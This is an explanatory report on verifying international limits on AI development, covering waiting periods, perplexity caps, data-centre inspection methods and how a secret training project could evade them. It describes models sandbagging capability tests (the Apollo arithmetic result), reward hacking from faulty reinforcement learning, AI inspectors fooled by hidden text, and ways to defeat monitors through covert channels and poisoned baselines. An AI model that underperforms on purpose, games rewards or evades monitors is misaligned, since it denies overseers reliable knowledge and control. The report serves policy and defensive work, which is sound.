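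Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) and finds it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would lead to dangerous abilities once the process takes off. Six waits would then add 84 days, and only if all progress stopped during each one.

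AI research would not stop during a waiting period, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the research group where Lifland works, and compare their results with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both forecasts rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty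 is high. But the reason the delay is modest, that researchers can keep using the previous AI model, does not depend on the details of the forecasting model.

Lifland also considers Anthropic's decision to delay one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued. In the model, this postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because researchers can still improve their methods during the delay and apply what they learn to the next run. Lifland calls this build-up a "software overhang" and worries that it could cause a sudden burst of progress when the run goes ahead, or that China could steal the unused ideas. This is the main reason the AI Futures Project prefers a cap on research compute to a delay in training.

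Inspecting a waiting period would take more than checking a date. Inspectors would need to know which model did each internal job, and to make sure that staff were not using the new model through a customer's account or borrowing a rival's model that had finished its own wait. The words "significantly greater capabilities" could also let a company avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into small ones. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

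### A limit on how well a model predicts

OpenAI proposes limiting ability more directly. On 30 November 2026, its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only when their safeguards are good enough. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a yardstick (Pachocki, 2026).

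Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next piece a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. The measurement applies to the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not gone through the later stages of training.

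*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a private collection of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These differences are small, but Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

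Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on a model's loss accounts for better algorithms for predicting text. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes this point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). If a company learns to reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the same limit still applies.

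Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss misses everything a model learns after the base stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The index is Anthropic's, but the losses are OpenAI's own figures, and the comparison is strong evidence against using loss alone.

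Kaplan also warns that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable, with almost no drawback. A limit on the base model would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. He thinks this could be the more dangerous way to make progress, because a model can learn to earn rewards in ways nobody intended. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some of its recent incidents.

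Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight models whose base versions have the same perplexity. Their ability still rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. On that evidence, a cap on loss would at best roughly halve the speed of progress, even if everyone obeyed it. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading companies. If they could no longer improve their base models, they would presumably put more effort into everything else, so the slowdown might well be smaller.

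The most basic problem for inspectors is that no common scale exists yet. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and their models divide text into pieces differently. Inspectors could remove some of the difference by testing every base model on the same secret text and calculating the loss per character. They would still have to know that the company had handed over its best base model and had not degraded it. Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside body to run such checks, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

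Kaplan would combine Amodei's waiting period with four measures: loss, the ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This covers more of what matters, but most of the measures besides loss require testing a model that may hide its abilities.

### When a model can recognise the test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. An AI developer facing a limit on what its models can do might be tempted to cheat in a similar way, by training a model to answer badly whenever a question looks like part of an inspection. It could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI suggests secure hardware that would prove the tested model is the one in use, which addresses substitution but not a model that underperforms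 on purpose.

A model can underperform on a test even if its developer is honest. In 2024 the testing firm Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with a document saying that a high score would lead to the removal of its mathematical abilities. The model got more questions wrong than it did without that warning. The experiment was artificial, but an international limit on ability would create the same incentive in the real world, and a model could encounter news reports about it.

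If a model passes a hard test that it could not have seen before, inspectors know it has the ability. If it fails, they learn much less, because the model may lack the ability, it may have failed deliberately, or the testers may have chosen its instructions and tools poorly. An ability limit is therefore hard to check, because it requires proof that a model *cannot* do something, which is the kind of result inspectors can trust least.

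Honest testing is also becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are among those getting harder to measure. A cap on research compute avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anyone has found a dangerous ability. But it also slows work that might have turned out to be harmless.

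## How could inspectors check a data centre without learning its secrets?

An inspector cannot tell what a data centre's chips are computing by walking between the racks. The owner could prove this by handing over the model weights, code and data, but those are what a rival most wants to steal. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

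Many of the proposed solutions go back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. Shavit proposed that chips keep traces of their activity, and that inspectors test a company's account of its training by repeating parts of that training in a data centre both sides trust. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors at a declared site have to establish that the company described its jobs truthfully, that those jobs obey the rule, and that the chips did nothing else. Finding undeclared sites requires separate methods.

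### From the company's statement to the verdict

Suppose a treaty lets companies run approved models but not train new ones. A company declares that one of its racks spent an hour answering customers' questions with an approved model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines a system that could check this claim roughly as follows:

1. The company gives the inspectors a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights.
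2. Network taps, which are devices on the rack's cables, record the questions going in and the answers coming out. They hash this traffic too, so the company cannot rewrite its records afterwards.
3. The inspectors pick a few of the recorded answers at random.
4. The company sends the matching questions and the model into a sealed room, where the computers have no outside connection. A computer there checks the hashes, runs the model again and compares the answers.
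5. The only thing that leaves the room is a short message saying whether everything matched.

A successful check shows that the recorded answers came from the approved model, but the rack may have done other work as well. Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore add "compute accounting" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the full study behind MIRI's summary. Inspectors add up the chip time that the verified jobs needed and see whether enough is left over for a violation.

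For example, a site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. If verified jobs account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 12,000 chip-hours equal 500 chips running all day. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, those chips would take 58 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling for a training run in MIRI's draft treaty. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 5 per cent would reach it in six days, so the accounting has to be more accurate at larger sites.

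### How many records must inspectors check?

Nobody could repeat all the work of a large data centre, so the inspectors rely on samples. The arithmetic is the same as for Dean and Larsen's 30 projects. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspectors check *n* at random, they find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| False records | 100 checked | 1,000 checked | 3,000 checked |
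|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 3/*f* checks. The total number of records hardly matters, so 3,000 checks are about as good for a billion answers as for a million. Inspectors can also spread the checks over a month by doing a hundred a day.

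The formula assumes that the company cannot predict or influence which records the inspectors will pick, and that a check always exposes a false record. If a check exposes only half of false records, the inspectors need about twice as many checks. The formula also assumes that honest records always pass. If one honest record in 1,000 fails for some technical reason, 3,000 checks will produce about three false alarms, and a company that falsifies one record in 1,000 will be hard to tell from an honest one. Baker and colleagues accept that sampling may not distinguish small violations from noise, and they limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months.

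A company could also put a month of forbidden training into one record out of a million. To counter this, inspectors should choose records in proportion to the chip time each one covers, as in Dean and Larsen's scheme. But no sample can include work that left no record, so inspectors also need the accounting.

### People, cameras and chips that keep logs

Visits are the method inspectors could use soonest. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave the building, which they could start immediately if governments let them in. They would learn how many chips the company has and how it arranges them, but not what the chips are computing.

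Inspectors could also learn about violations from a data centre's staff. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which are fairly simple and have precedents in other fields. If 50 people took part in a violation and each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64 per cent. But that calculation treats their decisions as independent, and a government could pick loyal people for the secret work and threaten the rest.

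Inspectors could also use a feature of some recent AI chips called "confidential computing". The chip encrypts its work and uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of which software it has loaded. By checking the signature, an inspector can confirm that the expected program is running without seeing the program. Baker and colleagues think that features like this could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

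But the company being inspected has the chip in its building, and if its engineers extract the key, they can sign any statement they like. MIRI, writing about chips that report their location, warns that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. The inspectors must also trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, which may be based in a rival country. Current versions also generally don't suit the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026.

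Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger arrangement that puts a separate secure processor next to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

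### Recording the traffic

A network tap does not require inspectors to trust the chip. Engineers from both sides can examine the tap before installing it, and Baker and colleagues say that some kinds could be added to existing hardware. But the recorded traffic may include customers' messages or parts of a model, so the recording is worth stealing. *A system overview* therefore separates the devices that collect evidence from the computers that analyse it. The collecting devices should be very simple, so that both sides can check that they do nothing except collect evidence.

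A tap on the rack's outside cables does not record what happens inside the rack, so the company could use spare capacity there to train a model and smuggle the result out in permitted answers. For example, whenever two words would do equally well, its software could pick one to stand for a 0 and the other for a 1. Engineers call this a covert channel.

A cruder approach is to limit the traffic without reading it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. Text takes up little space, so a group that generates a million pieces of text a second needs to send out only about 4 megabytes a second. To train a large model together, many such groups would normally have to exchange changes to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one complete exchange would be 2 terabytes and take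 nearly six days at that speed.

This approach reveals almost nothing about the company's work, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. A group of 128 chips could also train a model by itself, although it would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Repeating the work

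Running a job again gives strong evidence that the company described it correctly. To check a training run, inspectors would have the company save copies of the model at intervals. They would then start from one copy, apply the declared code and data, and see whether this produced the next copy.

Even two honest runs of the same computation can differ slightly, because chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Occasionally the difference changes a word in an answer, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that overcomes this problem for inference. If inspectors instead accept answers that are close but not identical, a dishonest company can use the permitted differences as a covert channel.

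Repeating a job also doesn't show whether it was allowed. Inspectors still have to examine the code and data, which could be designed to fool anyone who re-runs only part of the job. Baker and colleagues list detecting this kind of deception as an unsolved problem.

Repeating one job in every 1,000 from a site with 10,000 chips takes only about 10 chips, or somewhat more if the model is too large to fit on them. Building a cluster that both sides trust is harder. Each government would want to be sure that the other had not hidden a transmitter in it or altered a chip to approve false records. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues would keep the clusters small enough for both sides to guard them physically.

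Two groups are now testing parts of such a system on real machines. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips (Amodo, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, 2026). Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted verification devices to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes its findings, including the failures.

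### Proof without repetition

A zero-knowledge proof could make the trusted cluster unnecessary. Lawfare describes the general idea of privacy-preserving computation, in which one state runs agreed code on its private data and another can be certain of the result without seeing the data.

For an AI model, the company first commits to the weights, much as it would with a hash. Software then turns the model's calculation of an answer into a very large set of equations. The company produces a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations, including weights that match its commitment. Anyone can check the proof quickly without learning the weights.

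Producing these proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the inference itself, though researchers at the AViD workshop reported that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a system that uses a type of proof called a zkSNARK to show that a response came from a particular model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing.

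Random sampling would make even slow proofs practical. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the answer, proving one answer in 10,000 adds 10 per cent to the computing the company needs. A company that gives a million answers a day would then produce 100 proofs a day. If it used a different model for one answer in 100, the inspectors would probably detect this within a few days.

Such a proof prevents the company from substituting another model, but it does not show that the chips were idle the rest of the time. *A system overview* recommends sealed rooms for now, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" for when the technology matures.

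### Measuring the electricity

Power meters can help inspectors work out what else the chips were doing. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The data centre's power use rises and falls with this rhythm. Inference serves many unrelated requests, so its power use varies less regularly.

A company could try to disguise the rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested eight ways of doing so on simulated power readings. They assumed that a single meter, outside the company's control, measures the whole site's power at least twice a second. When the company did not try to disguise its training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

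The only disguise that worked against the method was extreme variation in the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with only one false alarm per 1,000 runs. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so almost no run would escape if the misses were unrelated. Presumably, a run that is well hidden in one period tends to be well hidden in the next, so the sampling formula is unreliable for repeated measurements of the same thing.

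In small training experiments, the disguise also meant that the company needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model. That would slow a cheating company considerably even if nobody caught it. However, the power readings came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre, and other work with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the alarm.

Measurements taken closer to the chips contain more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a fast current probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from the chip's own sensors and reached about 98 per cent. A company might falsify those readings, however, unless the hardware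 resists tampering.

Both methods use a classifier, a program that learns from examples of training and other work. Both had trouble with disguises that were missing from those examples. In the hardest case, the company mixed a large amount of inference with a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power and changes few weights. Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, though a second test that looked for each update of the weights restored it to at least 98 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari's rate fell to 43 per cent when the company had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

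### The supply-current experiment

Inspectors could learn what permitted work looks like and investigate anything else, so that they wouldn't have to anticipate every disguise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in November 2026. He attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small language model, trained it or sat idle.

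The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson gave a program only recordings of this work, divided into five-second windows. The program then scored how unusual each new window was. Kimpson used a separate set of recordings to set the score above which the program would flag a window.

Kimpson then tried to hide training in five ways:

- Time-sharing: training and inference took turns on the chip.
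- Co-location: both ran as separate processes, and training used the capacity that inference left spare.
- Jitter: the training steps came at irregular intervals.
- Padding: extra delays changed the rhythm of the steps.
- Power cap: the chip trained at a lower power limit.

The program flagged every window of co-location and at least 99.9 per cent of the windows for each of the other disguises, without having seen an example of any of them. In a continuous test, it raised an alarm when three of the last five windows looked unusual. It caught all 188 episodes of time-shared training, which lasted from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

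The method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. If the inspectors forget to record one permitted activity, they will usually notice. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, which he calls a loud failure.

A silent failure is more dangerous. Kimpson slipped 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level. The program then treated a wider range of behaviour as normal and no longer detected the best-hidden co-location run. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. An honest mistake could have a similar effect. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings from which the program learned what was normal, but included it in those used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

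Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training openly to see whether the monitor flags it. This would expose the honest mistake, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of undisguised training. But the monitor that Kimpson corrupted with 18 windows would pass this test, because it still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training while missing the hidden run. Inspectors would therefore need to test disguised training as well, and to watch closely while the company made the original recordings. They would also have to record on several days, because after a short recording from one day, the program flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

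Kimpson's set-up was very small compared with a data centre, with one model of 168 million weights running on one chip. A real company would run many models for millions of customers, and inspectors would need recordings of every permitted kind of work. Kimpson also did not test disguises tailored to defeat the program, or the diluted fine-tuning that had caused the most trouble in earlier studies.

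False alarms might also become a serious problem. At the experiment's rate of one per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 an hour. Even that low rate per chip is uncertain, because less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours was inference and the rest was idle time. An alarm doesn't show that the chip was training, since ordinary scientific computing set off the alarm almost continuously. As Kimpson says, an alarm is a reason to investigate, like an anomaly in a nuclear plant's records.

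### AI inspectors

Inspectors cannot use sensors and repeated calculations to tell whether a research project breaks a rule against improving AI capabilities. Somebody has to read the code and understand its purpose, and a human expert who did so would remember any good ideas in it. An AI inspector could read the code in a sealed room, report only "permitted" or "not permitted", and then be erased. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI system could check complicated properties in this way without revealing sensitive information, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

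Even a yes-or-no answer reveals a little information. A thousand such answers could carry at most 125 bytes, which is far too little to steal a model but possibly enough to reveal a useful research idea. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit their number.

It is harder to get both sides to trust the AI inspector. The state that trained it might have taught it to overlook certain things. The company could also hide text in its files that causes the AI to approve them, and if it had a copy of the inspector, it could try thousands of versions on that first. Both sides could test the inspector before using it, although a capable model may detect that it is being tested. Participants at the AViD workshop still treated confidential analysis by AI as a question for future research.

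### Layers, and how soon they could be ready

An evader can defeat any one of these methods, so Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, external sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. If three layers each missed a given violation 30 per cent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time.

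In practice, some failures would be related, because a government that controls the building, the chips and the employees can prepare all of them for the same deception. It will also look for the weakest point. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that a government could still get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner.

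In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose a simpler-sounding scheme. Data centres would install special-purpose verification hardware, and states would build a mutually verified data centre to analyse the evidence privately. The report deliberately makes the task hard by assuming that companies can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

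They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even then. The forecast depends on governments paying for the work, and it covers only what engineers could build, not whether rivals would accept it. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of research, but they emphasise that more access can often make up for missing technology.

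*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI during inference. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but none of the 20 is adequate if the operator is a highly capable state, which is the case that matters most for a treaty between the United States and China.

### Should inspectors concentrate on inference?

Much of the recent work aims to verify that a data centre is doing only inference. This is easier than checking training, because the inspectors know which models they should find and can test each answer separately. Companies also have a commercial reason to develop the technology, since it helps them detect tampering with their own models.

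Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into this approach, but does not think the work is useless or that everyone should switch to verifying training. Inference-only checks could support a coordinated worldwide pause on training. Verifying training is arguably more demanding, but would let some training continue within agreed limits. With only inference-only checks, governments could verify a complete ban but not a cap on the size of training runs, and a ban is probably harder to agree on.

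*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that even inference-only checks would substantially slow training only if they met at least one of three conditions. They could account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation, leaving little capacity for hidden training. They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a half-trained model would not survive. Or they could repeat answers accurately enough to reduce the capacity of covert channels below 0.01 per cent, making it hard to get a trained model out. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions.

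Successfully verifying inference may also matter less as AI improves, because AI researchers running approved models could design more dangerous ones. According to the commentary on *Article VII* of a draft treaty, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to be a major concern, but inference would become harder to monitor the longer governments waited.

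The blogger David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let them turn the data centres back on.

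## Could a secret project escape the inspectors?

A government that meant to break a compute limit would probably avoid buildings full of cameras and network taps, and use chips that it had never declared. How hard this would be depends mainly on how many chips it needed:

training compute = chips × top speed × utilisation × time

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run below their top speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed they reach in practice. Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes 800 H100s for a year, and a run of 10²⁶ takes 8,000.

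*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s, with their servers and network switches, need about 150 megawatts (MW), or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the smaller run would draw 1.2 MW and the larger one 12 MW.

The largest known AI data centre is far bigger. In November 2026 it was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, with about 1,037 MW of power capacity, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Colossus 2 in Memphis was close behind, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page puts its computing power at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts faster chips as several H100s. The table compares a year-long secret run with both sites, on the assumption that Colossus 2 also reaches 40 per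 cent utilisation.

| Size of run | H100s for one year | Power | Share of New Carlisle's power | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.12 MW | 0.01% | 37 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 1.2 MW | 0.1% | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 12 MW | 1.2% | 2.6 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 120 MW | 12% | 26 days |

The rows cover the range of proposed limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for controlling AI hardware, four of which cap training at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

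A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is still large, and by Kaplan's account most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less. A state with 8,000 hidden chips, good data and capable researchers could complete a run of that size within a year. It would also need compute for experiments beforehand, so the project would be larger or slower than the table suggests.

The power needed also depends on the type of chip. The newer chips in Colossus 2 need only about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, before cooling, which would cut the 12 MW to about 7. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 MW, according to the latest figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. At that rate, a state limited to Huawei's chips would need 17 MW.

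### What outsiders could see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect a violation. Five don't need the suspected state's permission: overhead images, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

In satellite images, a data centre is easiest to recognise by its cooling equipment, because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s has cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. That looks odd, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

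Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW and often miss smaller ones. Their main evidence is a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In his test, it recognised every one above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But if the boundary is roughly right, the year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP is just large enough to find, and the run of 10²⁵ FLOP is far too small.

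These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

Satellite images are much better for measuring a site than for finding it. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* put Colossus 2 in June 2026 at about 850 MW of computing based on its cooling equipment, about 900 MW based on its gas turbines, and at least 830 MW based on company filings. But the analysts already knew where the site was. Epoch AI told 404 Media for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using it.

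Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising, because heat is hard to mask, but they list an obvious way round them, which is to pump the heat into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues worked out how well this would hide an underwater data centre. The warming of the water is roughly

temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × speed of current × width × depth)

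A secret site could hide its waste heat from satellites by releasing it into coastal water. If 200 MW of heat enters a strip of sea 100 metres wide and mixes to a depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second limits the warming to 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Most coastal currents are faster than that. A 12 MW site would need a current of only one centimetre a second to stay within the same limit. In a still lake, 150 MW would warm the water by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which a satellite might detect.

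Building and running such a site would be much harder than cooling it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part and plugging it back in, but nobody could do that inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The builder would also need pressure-resistant hulls from a shipyard and one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay heavy power cables, and other governments can track both. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a cheating state to prefer a mine or an ordinary-looking factory, where staff and equipment could come and go without attracting attention.

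Electricity records could expose a factory that used far too much power, as the supply at Tarmiya in Iraq did. A data centre is unusual in drawing nearly the same power day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. American officials have identified 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A load of 1 MW could belong to a large hospital, and millions of American businesses use around 0.1 MW. If a search program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, checking five million buildings would produce 5,000 false leads.

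Foreign analysts would also need the electricity company's records, but a state could avoid creating any by generating its own power. Wasil and colleagues mention that it could put the data centre inside a power station. Scher and Thiergart note that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

### Purchases, informers and sudden visits

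Customs records might show a country importing far more chips than its declared sites could use, and banks could report large payments to chip dealers. These methods miss chips made domestically, chips bought years earlier, and purchases through shell companies. Baker and colleagues would also collect information from suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment. That should help detect a large site, but a small one can use the same cooling units as a supermarket.

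Spies and hackers could look for messages, budgets or building plans. They would learn little from the site's internet traffic, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and a secret project could disconnect from the internet. The project's researchers might be easier to trace. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. Inspectors could ask where a country's best AI researchers had gone, although missing papers would be weaker evidence now because AI companies already keep much of their work secret.

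Whistleblowers can reveal a site of any size. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them rewards, and cite as a precedent three people who shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. Small projects are less likely to be exposed this way too, since fewer people know about them. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project, as in the earlier example, the probability of at least one report falls from 64 per cent for a team of 50 to 26 per cent for a team of 15.

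AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who worked alongside a company's staff, questioned them and read the company's digital records could make it "extremely difficult to conduct unapproved training runs unnoticed". This is plausible for laboratories that inspectors already know about, but such access does not help them find an undeclared one.

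Inspectors need to act quickly on a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", which a member can demand at short notice if it suspects another of cheating. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. An area that size around a city would contain thousands of buildings that could house AI chips, so the tip has to be fairly precise. The host could also remove the evidence while it argued about access, as Iraq tried to do with its magnets. A fleet of lorries could carry away 8,000 chips, but the transformers and cooling equipment would probably stay behind, and the host would have to explain them.

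### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors might do better to follow the chips, using the same kind of bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors use for uranium:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed under supervision − chips counted at declared sites

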